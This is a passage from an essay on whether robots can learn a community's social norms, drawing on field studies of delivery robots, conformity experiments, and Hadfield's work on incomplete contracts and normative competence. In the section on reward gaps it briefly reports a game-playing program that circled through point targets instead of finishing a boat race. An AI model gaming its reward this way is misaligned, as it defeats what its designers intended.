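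The New York bins are a useful test of how much an upbringing would help a robot, because the people driving them had grown up learning social norms. People still misunderstood the bins. One girl thought a bin was refusing her rubbish when it was slow to react, and people took a bin's wobble on rough ground for a yes. This was partly because the drivers could not see or hear through the bins' own cameras and microphones. But a bin also has no face and few ways of moving, so even a driver who knew exactly what courtesy required might have had no way to show it.

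The people in Astor Place also hadn't grown up learning who gives way when a person and a robot meet on a narrow pavement, or whether one may move a robot that is in the way. They were still forming the expectations that Bicchieri's definition requires, partly by watching each other. So on some questions, even a robot that learned perfectly from the people around it would find no norm to learn. The new resident in the common room doesn't have this problem, because the others already know what they expect of a resident.

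### Little to lose from disapproval

A cold look works on the new resident because she has to live with the people around her, but a robot doesn't mind being disliked. In Gavrilets and Richerson's model, people follow a norm because they value it or because they want to avoid the consequences of breaking it. A robot has neither motive unless somebody builds it in. Even the diplomats who ignored New York's parking fines had brought norms from home.

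This difference matters less if a sanction is mainly information, as Leibo and colleagues hold. A robot that detected frowns and adjusted its behaviour would then be responding to sanctions, whether or not it felt anything. In practice, disapproval would work only if it reached something that can change what the robot does.

In Chicago, public disapproval changed the robots' behavior indirectly, through the company that operates them. Coco had changed its routing by the end of the week in which the video spread. Operators have reason to respond because they need customers, investors and the city's permission. But people enforce most small norms by scowling, and a company is much less likely to notice a pedestrian's scowl than a viral video or a petition.

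Some of the people who might correct a robot also hold back. The passers-by in Sydney who thought it rude to touch somebody else's property would probably not have pushed the robot aside for blocking their way. Others go much further. 404 Media mentions robots in Los Angeles that passers-by have knocked over. Humans mostly correct each other with something in between, such as a cough or an "excuse me". A newcomer can learn from these mild responses that they have done something wrong, without a fight, but these are the corrections least likely to have any effect on a robot.

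A robot could be built to respond to people's objections, for example by backing away when somebody says "excuse me". But its designers would have to decide whose objections count, because otherwise anyone could force it off the pavement by scowling at it. Humans face a similar problem, but they can usually tell a fair complaint from bullying.

### Many copies of one newcomer

A person who mislearns a rule usually makes the mistake alone, but robots in a fleet usually share software, so they can all make the same mistake together. Suppose a fleet has 800 robots, about as many as Serve uses on an average day, and each has a 1% chance per day of misjudging some situation. If their mistakes are independent, about eight robots get it wrong on a typical day, and more than 20 hardly ever do. If instead they share a fault that appears on one day in a hundred, all 800 get it wrong that day and none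 do on the other 99. The average is eight a day in both cases, but it is easier for a city to cope with eight misbehaving robots a day than with 800 at once.

The blockage in Lincoln Park was a small case of this. Coco did not mention a software update in its statement, but a single error sent several robots from one station the same way at the same time. One robot alone might not have bothered anyone. Human couriers leaving a depot together could also have filled the pavement, but they would probably have seen the runner coming and moved aside.

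Shared software also spreads corrections. If residents complain that one robot stands in doorways, its operator can fix the habit in every robot overnight. A fleet can therefore learn faster than a human community, where parents have to teach each child separately.

But norms vary from place to place. Serve Robotics (2026) was operating in 44 cities across 14 American states by May, and Starship's robots work in eight countries. Bu and colleagues cite a comparison of San Francisco, Tokyo and Dubai that found strong differences in how citizens respond to robots. A correction that pleases pedestrians in one city could therefore make robots ruder in another if it is copied to every robot. An operator can avoid this by keeping separate settings for each place, but then it has to learn each place's customs separately and loses much of the advantage of copying.

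Identical robots also make it harder for people to keep track of which one they have corrected. The woman with the armchair knows which care assistant she spoke to last week and can judge whether he has remembered. If the nursing home had three identical robots, she might not know whether the one approaching her chair had learned anything from her complaint about another. If the robots did share a memory, telling her so would help.

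### On somebody else's errand

Robots and human couriers both work for operators, among people who never agreed to have them there. But a courier is also a member of the public, with her own claim to use the pavement and some freedom in how she follows instructions. If an app directs her to wait in front of a wheelchair ramp, she can wait somewhere else. A robot has only as much discretion as its makers and operator have given it.

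That makes the operator's interests more important. In the second quarter of 2026, advertising brought in nearly half of Serve Robotics' revenue from food delivery. Advertisers pay for attention, which polite people on a pavement mostly try not to demand. Serve therefore has a reason to send its robots where crowds will see them, though that doesn't mean it does. The robots' cameras raise a similar issue. According to 404 Media, Serve gave the Los Angeles police footage from one of its robots in 2023. A pedestrian who steps aside for a robot has no obvious way to find out where the video will go.

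People seem to understand that they are also dealing with whoever is responsible for the robot. In both New York and Sydney, some people looked around for the person in charge before doing anything else. Bu and colleagues conclude that people usually work out who deployed a robot, and why, before they decide how to treat it. The interviews cannot establish that order, because they took place after the encounters. The videos are better evidence. In one, a girl sees a bin moving and immediately asks a bystander whose it is.

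Yu and colleagues call bystanders "non-obligated", meaning that they have no duty to take part in the robot's work, but many take part anyway. In earlier field studies, pedestrians cleared obstacles for stranded robots and pushed robots through heavy snow. Some researchers worry that this help is invisible, unpaid labour for the operator. The helpers in Sydney mostly enjoyed themselves, and a few thought they were helping to train the robot. But they had chosen to stop, unlike a wheelchair user who has to wait for a robot to move off the ramp.

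Consent is a bigger problem indoors. A pedestrian can cross the road to avoid a delivery robot, but the residents of a nursing home cannot easily avoid one that spends every afternoon in their common room. They also have the least say over whether the home keeps it.

### Which human norms carry over?

People hold different people to different norms. A daughter who billed her mother for a lift to the hospital would shock people, but a taxi driver can charge for the same trip without offending anyone. Which norms apply when the driver, or the care assistant, is a machine?

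Reinecke and Earp, writing with three colleagues in *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms* (2025), start from a model of relationships between humans. It describes each kind of relationship by how strongly people expect it to serve four functions:

- *care*: meeting someone's basic needs without asking for anything in return;
- *transaction*: keeping track of benefits so that each side gets a fair return;
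- *hierarchy*: one side having authority over the other;
- *mating*: sex, or finding and keeping a partner.

In a representative sample of Americans, people expected a lot of care between siblings, little transaction or hierarchy, and no mating at all. They expected less care but more transaction and hierarchy between a boss and an employee. These expectations predicted how wrong other people would find particular acts. For instance, people judged refusing a reasonable order more harshly in relationships where hierarchy was strongly expected, and neglecting someone's feelings more harshly where care was strongly expected. The expectations predicted these judgements better than the two people's relatedness or emotional closeness did.

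None of the four functions fits a machine neatly. Reinecke and Earp assume that AI systems are not sentient and will not become so in the foreseeable future. If so, an AI companion has no needs for its user to meet, and it is unclear how anyone could return a favour from it. Every exchange also involves a third party, the developer or operator. Reinecke and Earp predict that people will mostly reject norms that ask them to make serious sacrifices for an AI or that allow flirting with one, and that many will resist taking orders from one. They expect human norms to carry over best in ordinary, low-stakes roles such as assistant.

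These are predictions, and the paper proposes a way to test them but reports no results. Participants would rate, for example, how important it is for a human teacher or an AI teacher to encourage a student. They would also rate how important it is for the student to treat each teacher in certain ways. The comparison matters because, as Reinecke and Earp note, people can react differently to identical actions by humans and by AI systems. A care robot that exactly copied a good care assistant's behaviour could therefore still get some things wrong.

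Surveys alone may not settle the question, because how people treat machines can differ from what they say about them. Reinecke and Earp cite evidence that people deny AI systems have desires, such as a desire for money, but act as though they do. The street studies fit this pattern. In Sydney, one helper "felt bad for" the robot, and another replied "Cheers, mate!" when its screen displayed a thank-you. Neither response took any effort, so both are compatible with the prediction that people will resist care that demands much of them. But some of the concern was for a human, as when one helper worried that somebody's delivery would be late.

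Whether a norm binds the newcomer or the people around the newcomer may matter as much as the norm's function. Many rules about what a newcomer may do to others protect those people, who need the same protection from a robot. For example, a robot standing in a doorway blocks it as much as a person would. Rules about what others owe the newcomer are harder to apply to robots, because they usually assume that the newcomer can get tired, hungry or embarrassed. When a robot seems to have a claim on people, the claim often belongs to someone it is working for, such as a customer waiting for dinner to be delivered.

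The tea trolley involves both kinds of rule. If the care robot joins the queue to fetch a cup for the man with a tremor, it shouldn't push in, because the people waiting would lose their turns. But the residents normally let him go first, and while he fetched his own tea, nobody needed to know why. If they do it because he is entitled to his tea early, the robot should perhaps inherit his place, but if they do it because he finds it hard to stand, the robot can wait at the back while he stays in his chair.

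## Do robots change the norms of the people around them?

Suppose the care robot serves tea first to whoever calls out. A month later, the residents, who used to wait their turn, all call out. They may only have learned how to get the robot to serve them. They may think the home now allows shouting for tea, since nobody has stopped the robot from rewarding it. Or a few people may have started it, and the rest felt foolish waiting quietly while others were served.

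Psychologists divide social influence into two kinds. *Informational influence* occurs when people treat what others say or do as evidence because they want to be right. *Normative influence* occurs when people go along with others because they want acceptance or fear disapproval. A machine can easily have informational influence without normative influence. For example, drivers follow a satnav because it probably has the right route, and rarely because they want its approval.

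Informational influence can still change a norm, because norms depend on what people believe about each other. A visitor who watches the robot roll past the tea queue may conclude that queueing is optional here, even if she doesn't care about the robot's approval. The queue would disappear only if enough residents changed what they expect of one another. Most experiments with robots have measured a much smaller effect, usually on one person's answer a few seconds or minutes after one encounter.

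### Peer pressure from machines

The psychologist Solomon Asch published the standard test of normative influence in 1951. A participant judges the length of a line after several other people, all secretly working for the experimenter, have given the same wrong answer. The right answer is obvious, so anyone who repeats the wrong one is probably trying to fit in. In *Children conform, adults resist* (2018), Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues used a group of robots to apply the pressure, and found that the robots swayed children but not adults.

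Adults sometimes conform to a group of robots, though not in every study. *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies in which people conformed, one by Nicole Salomons and colleagues in 2018 and the other, *Adults still can't resist*, by Xin Qin and colleagues in 2022. It also cites two studies, from 2014 and 2016, that found no such effect.

Task difficulty may explain part of the disagreement. A robot's opinion adds nothing when people can see the answer for themselves, but it might when they are unsure. *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2026) reviews work that separated normative from informational influence. In that work, normative influence came mainly from other humans, while computers and robots had about as much informational influence as humans did.

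Pusceddu and colleagues chose a task with no wrong answers. Seventeen students and researchers in Ghent looked at sets of pictures and picked which of two words suited each set better. An earlier group of 60 people had found both words about equally apt. Two robot heads then announced their own choices, and participants could keep their answer or change it. They changed it in 23% of trials (15 of 66) when both robots disagreed with them, and in less than 3% when only one did.

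One of the robots also talked as if it had values. When it was shown a picture of a parent and child, it said how wonderful it is to have someone taking care of you, while the other robot praised the pastel colours. Most participants could tell the two robots apart, and they rated the first one as more loyal but were no more likely to follow its choices.

The gap between one dissenting robot and two looks like peer pressure, but it could also arise because two opinions are better evidence than one. When the robots disagreed with each other, their opinions cancelled out. People also gave up very little by switching, because either word would do. Without a comparison group that faced two humans, it is unclear whether 23% is a lot.

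### A question that made a wrong seem less wrong

Robots may also influence people by accident. Suppose someone tells a robot to punch Sean, and the robot asks whether they mean Sean McColl or Sean Bailey. The question suggests that the robot would punch one of them, even if a later check would block the action. In their 2019 paper *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, Jackson and Williams trace this problem to the order in which robots process speech. A typical system asks for clarification as soon as it detects an ambiguity, before checking whether any version of the order is acceptable.

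They tested the effect on 58 Americans, who watched short videos of a person talking to Pepper, a child-sized humanoid robot. The first video showed that the computers in the room were running an experiment. In the second, half the participants saw the person tell Pepper to knock over the computer, and Pepper asked whether to knock over the left one or the right one. The other half saw the same exchange with "inspect" instead of "knock over". Before and after the second video, participants rated how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over a computer, from 1 (completely impermissible) to 7.

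Ratings rose more among participants who had heard the improper question, by about one standard deviation (95% credible interval 0.5 to 1.6), which is a large difference for a ten-second video. Participants also became more inclined to think the robot would consider the act permissible, by about the same amount.

Jackson and Williams point out a weakness in this result. The two groups heard different human orders as well as different robot questions. A person who calmly tells a robot to knock over a computer may suggest that the computer doesn't matter, whatever the robot replies.

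Their later experiment removes this problem, though its main purpose was to test a repair. In *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, Jackson and Williams describe a robot that checks every reading of an ambiguous order before it replies. It simulates each reading in a copy of its model of the world and rejects any that would require a forbidden action or that it could not carry out. What it does next depends on how many readings survive:

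- if none do, it explains why it cannot carry out any of them;
- if one does, it says that it assumes this is what the person meant, and does it;
- if several do, it asks which of those the person meant and ignores the rest.

If someone tells the robot to get the vase and there are two, one plastic and one too fragile for it to handle, the robot fetches the plastic one and explains why it left the other. The method depends on someone telling the robot beforehand what is forbidden. It also becomes unwieldy with orders like "Take the thing to the place", which could have thousands of interpretations.

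To test the repair, Jackson and Williams showed 80 people a video of an office worker who decides he deserves a bonus and asks the robot Pepper to steal the cash box. The office has two cash boxes. In one version Pepper asks which one he means, and in the other it says it cannot steal either because stealing is forbidden. People who saw the refusal thought it less permissible for the robot to comply than people who saw the question did. The data were about 19 times more likely if the refusal had this effect than if it had none.

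Both groups heard the same human make the same improper request, so the difference must come from the robot's reply. The experiment can't show whether the question weakened the norm or the refusal strengthened it, because nobody saw a version in which the robot said nothing. The refusal may have worked as mild disapproval. Jackson and Williams planned to try stronger replies, including rebukes.

However, "weakening human moral norms" overstates these findings. In both experiments, people rated what *the robot* could permissibly do. People who come to think that Pepper may knock over a computer needn't think that they may do it themselves. Jackson and Williams also leave open why the ratings changed. Participants may have decided that the computers were unimportant, or that the robot's makers had a good reason to let it knock things over. In either case, they would have changed their view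 of the facts while still accepting the norm against destroying other people's property.

### Knowing better or fitting in

A robot that argues its case can be much more persuasive than one that only states an opinion. González-Oliveras and colleagues had 22 secondary-school students in Sweden work through a geometry problem with a robot head called Furhat. The solution used a theorem from class that an angle at the centre of a circle is twice the angle at the edge that spans the same arc. The robot insisted that the angle at the centre was four times as large.

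All 22 students knew enough to see that the robot was wrong. Before the robot made its claim, 21 of them had cited the theorem, stated the right relation or used it in a calculation, and the other did so during the argument that followed. Three students nonetheless accepted the robot's answer at once, another 11 accepted it after a debate, and eight never did.

The students who did not give in had rated themselves better at mathematics beforehand (0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.48 for those who gave in after a debate) and used AI chatbots less. With so few students, these differences are leads for further research, as González-Oliveras and colleagues say. The study also had no comparison with a human partner making the same false claim, so some students might have given in to any confident classmate.

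Giving in also does not show that a student believed the robot, since some may have wanted to end the argument. Trust in the robot's mathematics was the same in both groups at the start and rose among the students who gave in after debating. Their trust had dropped again by the final questionnaire, before anyone had told them that the robot was wrong, so some of the robot's effect on them seems to have worn off within the session.

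The result is striking because people can check a theorem without asking anyone, but for the same reason mathematics may be a poor guide to norms. Whether the armchair is taken depends on what the other residents think. If a robot told a new resident that anyone could sit there, she could try it and see how the others reacted.

In *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues (2026) tried to measure both kinds of influence at once. Sixty Americans played an assistant physician deciding between two illnesses. They saw one symptom and up to three earlier diagnoses, some by human clinicians and some by AI. Each of these clues was right two times out of three.

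Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the value of such a clue exactly. It doubles the odds of the illness it points to. Starting from even odds, one clue makes the odds 2 to 1 (a probability of 67%), two clues that agree make them 4 to 1 (80%), and three make them 8 to 1 (89%). Zhong and colleagues estimated a weight β for each type of clue, such that in the participants' minds the clue multiplied the odds by

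2^β.

A weight of 1 means people gave the clue exactly the importance it deserved. The estimated weights were 1.41 for the symptom, 1.00 for a human's advice and 0.87 for an AI's. At these weights, a single human diagnosis would move somebody from 50% to 67%, and a single AI diagnosis to about 65%. The difference is statistically significant but small.

Because the two kinds of adviser were equally accurate, Zhong and colleagues attribute the gap to normative influence, which they think humans have and AI mostly lacks. The experiment doesn't clearly support this. People gave human advice no more weight than its accuracy warranted, so they weren't deferring to humans to fit in. They may instead have doubted that the AI was as accurate as the instructions claimed, and Zhong and colleagues concede that participants could have thought the humans' advice better. In a second study, in which the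 advisers' accuracy varied, the preference for humans disappeared.

### Learning by watching

Children pick up many norms by watching others. Adults may do the same with robots, for which few norms exist yet. In *Should I Help a Delivery Robot?*, Chi, Mehrotra and colleagues (2024) showed 210 Americans videos of a simulated city in 2050, where pedestrians and delivery robots share the streets. Each participant watched people helping people, people helping robots, or robots helping people. The helper warned of a car, pointed out a closed road, or picked up misplaced rubbish.

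Before and after, participants rated how far the kind of help they had watched was expected, on a scale from −10 (prohibited) through 0 (allowed) to 10 (required). They then rated how far they themselves would be obliged to help a robot or a person in a similar situation. The averages were:

| Participants watched | Help of this kind, before | Help of this kind, after | I should help a robot | I should help a person |
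|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots helping people | 2.58 | 4.18 | 4.31 | 4.51 |
| People helping robots | 3.19 | 4.72 | 2.23 | 4.58 |
| People helping people | 4.01 | 6.99 | 1.58 | 4.49 |

The rise from before to after is weak evidence by itself. Every group watched helpful behaviour and then answered the same questions again, so participants could easily guess what the researchers hoped to find. The differences between groups in the column about helping a robot are more informative, because participants were randomly assigned to what they watched. People who had watched robots help felt about as obliged to help a robot as to help a person. Their average sense of obligation to help a robot was roughly 0.6 standard deviations higher than that of people who had watched humans help robots.

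The pattern looks more like reciprocity, in which people give some help to robots that help people, than imitation. The second group had watched people help robots, so imitation should have given them the strongest sense of duty to do the same, but it didn't. They also held other people to a higher standard than themselves, rating a pedestrian's duty to help a robot at 4.72 and their own at 2.23, much like the four-year-olds who say that everyone should share but expect not to do it themselves.

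Nobody in this experiment had to help an actual robot. Three of the four researchers work for the Honda Research Institute, and the paper's stated aim is to get people to help robots. However, participants who were more familiar with delivery robots thought them more socially capable, and those who thought this tended to feel less strongly that people ought to help them. If familiarity causes the difference, people could feel less duty to help a robot in difficulty as robots become common.

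Seeing a machine appear to change its mind can also influence people. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, had a chatbot try to persuade 480 people in Japan to eat more regular or balanced meals. In three of the four conditions, a second chatbot called Yuu joined the conversation as someone else to be persuaded. Yuu raised doubts at first, but in two of these conditions it said in the third of five rounds that it was convinced. Participants' attitudes changed more in those two conditions than when they faced the persuader alone, and they changed most when participants had first chatted with Yuu about everyday habits. When Yuu never said it was convinced, participants' attitudes changed less.

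The friendly chat helped, which suggests normative influence, since small talk about sleep or cleaning gives people no reason to think Yuu knows more about breakfast. But the setup may have exaggerated the effect. Before the conversation, participants practised judging whether a chatbot had accepted an argument, so they were probably watching for Yuu to give in.

### One machine in a group

A norm belongs to a group, but most of these experiments put one person in front of one or two machines. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) came closer to testing a group norm by having groups of three people and one computer program play ten rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every player received 100 tokens and chose how many to put in a shared pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally among the four. Each token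 put in the pot was therefore worth 1.5 tokens to the group but only 0.375 to the player who gave it, so a player earned the most by giving nothing while the others gave everything.

Some groups believed that the fourth player was human and others believed it was an AI, but this made almost no difference. Across 236 participants, average contributions in the two conditions differed by 0.4 tokens, and a formal test ruled out a difference of more than 5 tokens. Players' views of what others gave, and of what they ought to give, were also nearly the same. Participants then played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with someone they took to be a member of their group, and their belief about the fourth player again made no difference.

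Whether a machine can change a norm depends more on the program's behaviour than on its label. In some groups the program gave all its tokens every round, in others it gave none, and in the rest it matched the group's previous average. Mutzner and colleagues expected the generous program to raise the humans' contributions and the selfish one to lower them. Neither did so significantly, and groups with the selfish program did not have the lowest average.

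One machine that never contributed apparently did not make the three people in its group less cooperative. But the players saw only the total in the pot, so they could not tell that one member was contributing nothing. In a common room, by contrast, everybody can see who jumps the queue. Mutzner and colleagues accept that their result may depend on this anonymity, and perhaps also on humans being in the majority. They cite Kinga Makovi and colleagues, who found that people cooperate less when they believe all their partners are machines.

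Outside the laboratory, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026), in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, tested whether a machine's approval works as a sanction. They randomly assigned 2,442 Reddit posts and comments to nine groups. One group received nothing. Each post or comment in the other eight received an award worth about a dollar, either from an account that looked human or from one whose message began "I'm a bot, beep boop". The message praised the writer's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or said the post had won a lottery.

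Praise did not make people post more over the next 12 hours, whoever sent it. Their later posts did not contain more of the reasoning, emotional language or moral language they had been praised for. Those who won the bot's lottery wrote less than people who had received nothing (*p* = 0.009 for total length), but Oda and colleagues made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so this difference may be due to chance. People were more likely to send a thank-you message to a human than to a bot.

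Awards from humans mostly failed too, so the result doesn't show that people are immune to bots. A one-dollar badge from a stranger may be too weak a reward to change anyone's habits. Still, the larger effects come from laboratory studies, where participants had agreed to pay attention to a machine, while the Reddit users were going about their ordinary business.

### How long the effects last

None of these experiments shows a robot producing a lasting change in a norm. Pusceddu and colleagues recorded switches within seconds. Jackson and Williams, and Chi and colleagues, took their final ratings in the same session as the videos. Mutzner and colleagues checked whether cooperation carried over into a different game, but people played it directly after the first. Oda and colleagues followed people for the longest time but found almost no effect. Jackson and Williams asked in 2019 whether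 a robot's influence would last after people left the room, and these later studies don't answer that question.

That does not show that the effects fade. A brief experiment could underestimate what a robot does to a community. Participants met the machine once, whereas residents of a nursing home might see theirs every afternoon for years and influence one another as well. Oda and colleagues cite simulations in which bots with little influence over any one person still influence a whole network. But those people were simulated, and real people get used to things. The resident who took the robot's behaviour for a change in the rules might learn within a week that the robot's behaviour doesn't affect them.

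A proper test would follow groups of people over several months. Researchers could put a robot that never queues into the common rooms of some homes and one that always queues into the common rooms of others, ask residents what they expect of each other, and then remove the robots. If residents who had lived with the robot that never queued still queued less than the others six months later, and new arrivals who had never met it learned to do the same, the robot would have changed a norm.

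### Care, consent and courtesy

Some philosophers of technology argue more broadly that robots will change norms even if they behave impeccably, whether or not the norms they follow are fair or up to date. A new machine lets people do things in new ways, people develop rules for using it, and those rules can displace older ones that people would rather have kept.

Voice assistants have tended to work best with blunt commands, and one worry is that people who give them orders all day may start to talk to their families in the same way. In a 2019 YouGov survey, more than half of voice assistant users said they were rude to their devices, but the survey didn't measure whether this made them ruder to people. The people in Astor Place who thanked a rubbish bin were polite even though they didn't need to be. A study could settle much of this by recording how families talk to each other before and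 after they get a voice assistant.

Sex robots never refuse, and one concern is that their users may come to expect the same from human partners. This would be serious if true, but the experiments on conformity and persuasion provide no evidence for or against it, because they tested only opinions or small favours. It remains a conjecture about how far habits formed with machines carry over to people. A robot that followed human norms of consent would sometimes have to refuse, so one that never does is also an odd example of a well-behaved robot.

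The psychologist Sherry Turkle has warned that if we let machines comfort lonely people, we may come to accept simulated care as good enough. Patients and nurses would also need new rules for a robot that had a perfect bedside manner but could not give medicine or deal with an emergency. Patients would have to remember not to ask it for more painkillers, and nurses not to leave patients alone with it for too long.

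We hardly need an experiment to know that people who share a ward with a robot will work out how to live with it, as passers-by in New York did with the bins. But new rules about a robot don't have to replace old rules about people. A nurse can learn when to step in for the robot and still believe that patients deserve human company.

Researchers could measure whether robots displace human care, for instance by counting how often relatives visit and how long staff stay to talk. Simply comparing nursing homes that have robots with those that don't could mislead. A home may buy a robot because it can't find enough staff, and its residents would then get less human company than those elsewhere even if the home never used the robot. A fairer test would take homes that all want a robot, choose at random which get one first, and compare the two groups while the others wait.

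## Why should a robot follow a community's norms, even arbitrary ones?

If the care robot parks in front of the armchair, nobody gets hurt and everyone still gets their tea. People's disapproval won't bother the robot either. So the reason to bother teaching it a rule about a chair is less obvious than the reason it must keep the fire door clear.

There are several independent arguments for having a robot follow a community's norms, even arbitrary ones. One is about the people who share a room with the robot, another is about the limits of its instructions, and a third is about what sustains any set of rules.

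### A robot that people can predict

As Malle and Scheutz argued in *Moral Competence in Social Robots* (2014), any robot that works with people, helps them or looks after them needs moral competence. Their account of this competence begins with a system of norms and the language to talk about them, then adds moral thought and feeling, decisions, and communication.

A robot should follow norms partly because they let strangers predict each other. A resident carrying a full cup can pass behind the tea queue without watching it, because she knows how people in queues move. If the robot queues the same way, she can predict it too, without first learning anything about robots.

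Being predictable may also make a newcomer easier to like. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* reviews evidence that people and other animals prefer familiar things, and that unexpected events usually cause an unpleasant kind of arousal. Much enforcement of norms may simply be people acting less friendly towards someone whose unfamiliar behaviour makes them feel bad. If so, it hardly matters whether a norm has a point, because a robot that breaks a pointless norm is just as surprising as one that breaks a useful norm.

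Predictability is a weaker reason to follow human norms than it seems. People can learn to predict a machine that follows none of them, as they do with trams. If the robot always stopped a metre away from anybody and beeped, the staff would be used to it within a week. Following existing norms spares them that week of adjustment, and is a much bigger help to residents with poor memories and to visitors. Predictability is also a reason to do what people usually do, even when they think they ought to do something else. If most visitors walk past the hand gel at the door, a robot carrying food could do the same without surprising anyone.

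A robot's good manners may also lead people to trust it too much. Someone who has watched it queue politely for a month may assume it would also know what to do if a resident choked, but good manners are poor evidence of that.

### When the instructions run out

The second argument comes from economics and contract law. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) starts from the idea of a complete contract, which would specify what an agent receives for every action in every possible situation. Nobody can write such a contract, because people can't foresee everything, extra clauses take time to draft, and some facts are impossible to prove to a court. Even a seemingly complete agreement, such as one to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Sometimes the parties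 leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later.

A robot's reward function, the formula that scores its actions during training, has the same kinds of gaps. OpenAI rewarded a program for the points it earned in a boat-racing game, and the program learned to circle through targets that gave points instead of finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard such mistakes as routine and largely unavoidable. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, for which a complete contract would need to define the right reward for every possible answer to every possible input.

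Their main example comes from a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When a vase of water is later placed in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward depends only on boxes. A person whose contract also mentions only boxes would walk around the vase, because law and custom add unwritten terms to her contract. She knows that if she knocked it over, she might have to pay for it, lose future work or face criticism, and would probably feel ashamed.

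Adding "don't break things" to the robot's instructions would not solve the problem. If the boxes hold equipment for badly injured patients and there isn't time to go around the vase, most people would sacrifice it. But suppose the vase is sacred, and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that building a community's particular norms into a robot is as hopeless as writing a complete contract. The robot needs to be able to work out what the people around it would sanction.

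Gillian Hadfield calls this ability *normative competence*. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, she, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell define it as a computational skill with three parts: noticing social sanctions, working out which behaviour each one was aimed at, and changing later actions accordingly. In a talk called *Alignment is social* (2025), Hadfield says that humans have this ability in a general form, so any of us could work out the rules of another community, anywhere and at any time, by watching. The essay separates competence from *normative compliance*, which is principled adherence to the rules. The distinction matters because someone can read a community's norms well and still break them, as a good pickpocket does.

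The person carrying boxes complies partly because she would suffer if she didn't. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield admit that outside penalties are hard to apply to a machine. They propose to copy internalisation instead, by building the robot to count predicted disapproval as a loss. A simple way to write this down is

score = r − λq

where r is the reward for the task, q is the probability that the community would judge the action wrong, and λ is the weight that the designers give to that judgement. Take some invented numbers: λ is 20, the straight path earns 10, and the detour earns 7 and offends nobody. If people would almost certainly object to a broken vase (q = 0.9), the straight path scores −8 and the robot goes around. If the boxes are urgent and hardly anyone would object (q = 0.1), it scores 8 and the robot goes straight on. A community can raise q by objecting more often, but it has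 no influence over λ. If the designers set λ to zero, the robot can predict every scowl perfectly and ignore them all.

The vase example is dated. A robot directed by one of today's language models would probably steer around the vase without being told to, because these models learn from text full of people upset about broken things. But none of that text mentions the armchair, so the argument now applies mainly to local norms, many of them arbitrary, which a robot can learn only on the spot. Wynn and colleagues found that language models are bad at this.

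There are other ways to fill the gaps. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) recommends asking what the people affected would agree to if they could bargain. A driver who reasons this way can see that an "emergency vehicles only" sign may no longer matter once the emergency is over. The AI company Anthropic also favours judgement in its 2026 constitution for its models, arguing that clear rules "fail to anticipate every situation" (quoted in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, 2026).

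Either method could handle the vase. Either could also handle the armchair, since everyone would presumably agree to leave it to the woman who loves it. But the robot would first have to notice that she loves it and that the others respect this. So a robot that reasons about fair agreements still needs the community's norms as evidence, but it doesn't have to treat them as final, which is an advantage when the norms are bad.

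The Knight essay concedes that community norms also have gaps. For example, no custom settles whether a robot may take the place in the queue of the man with a tremor. When no custom applies, humans turn to elders, managers and courts, and the essay argues that AI systems will need something similar.

### Why people punish on each other's behalf

The third argument is that a newcomer who ignores a community's rules could weaken them for everyone, because rules may last only while people see others upholding them. The most careful version of this idea is a model by Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast. They built it to explain law, but it also applies to norms because it contains no police or courts that can force anyone to do anything. Most theories of norms are about why people comply, but Hadfield and Weingast focus on why people punish, because if people punish reliably,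 self-interest will make others comply.

In *What is Law?* (2011), Hadfield and Weingast describe two buyers who deal with the same seller again and again. The seller sometimes has a chance to cheat, and a buyer's only weapon is to stay away for one round. Suppose that the price is £10 and that delivering properly costs the seller £6, so an honest sale makes £4 and cheating saves £6. Ignore the small discount people apply to future money. If only the cheated buyer stays away, the seller loses £4 and cheating pays. If both stay away, the seller loses £8 and it doesn't. In general, a lone boycott fails and a joint one works when

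δP/(1 + δ) < c < 2δP/(1 + 2δ)

where P is the price, c is the cost of delivering properly, and δ is the value today of a pound in the next round. The buyers can therefore protect themselves only if each will punish wrongs done to the other.

**The buyers need a shared classification.** They may disagree about what counts as cheating. One may mind late delivery and the other poor packaging, and neither can directly observe what the other thinks. To boycott together, they need a public way of sorting acts into punishable and not punishable, and each must know that the other is using it. A guild, a council of elders or a court can provide this. In medieval Iceland, an official called the lawspeaker declared the rules, and private people enforced them. The Knight essay calls the classification culture when nobody announces it and people infer it from each other's behaviour. Experiments with people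 give this step some support. *Punish and Voice* reports that punishment increased cooperation in a laboratory game when players combined it with signals about the norm.

Buyers need a reason to join a boycott when someone else was cheated. In the model, when a seller cheats buyer A, buyer B also refuses to buy, to show that the shared classification of what counts as cheating still suits her. If she kept buying, A would infer that she had given up on the classification and would stop boycotting too. The seller could then cheat them both for good. Giving up one purchase to keep this protection is worthwhile for B only if the classification forbids enough of what she herself regards as cheating, and if she cares enough about the future.

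**Compliance follows.** The seller expects a joint boycott and delivers properly. If everyone's beliefs are right, nobody has to boycott again.

People in the common room do something similar when they object to someone jumping the queue behind them. They haven't lost a place, but they want others to speak up when they do lose one.

People could have other motives for punishing. Hadfield said in her talk that people also punish because others would punish them for failing to, a motive the 2011 model deliberately leaves out. The Knight essay treats the motive as an open question and mentions that a taste for punishing wrongdoers may be innate. People's motives affect how fragile a community's rules are. Those who scowl because they enjoy it will go on scowling after others have stopped, so an indifferent robot would be less likely to discourage them.

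### Does the model apply to robots?

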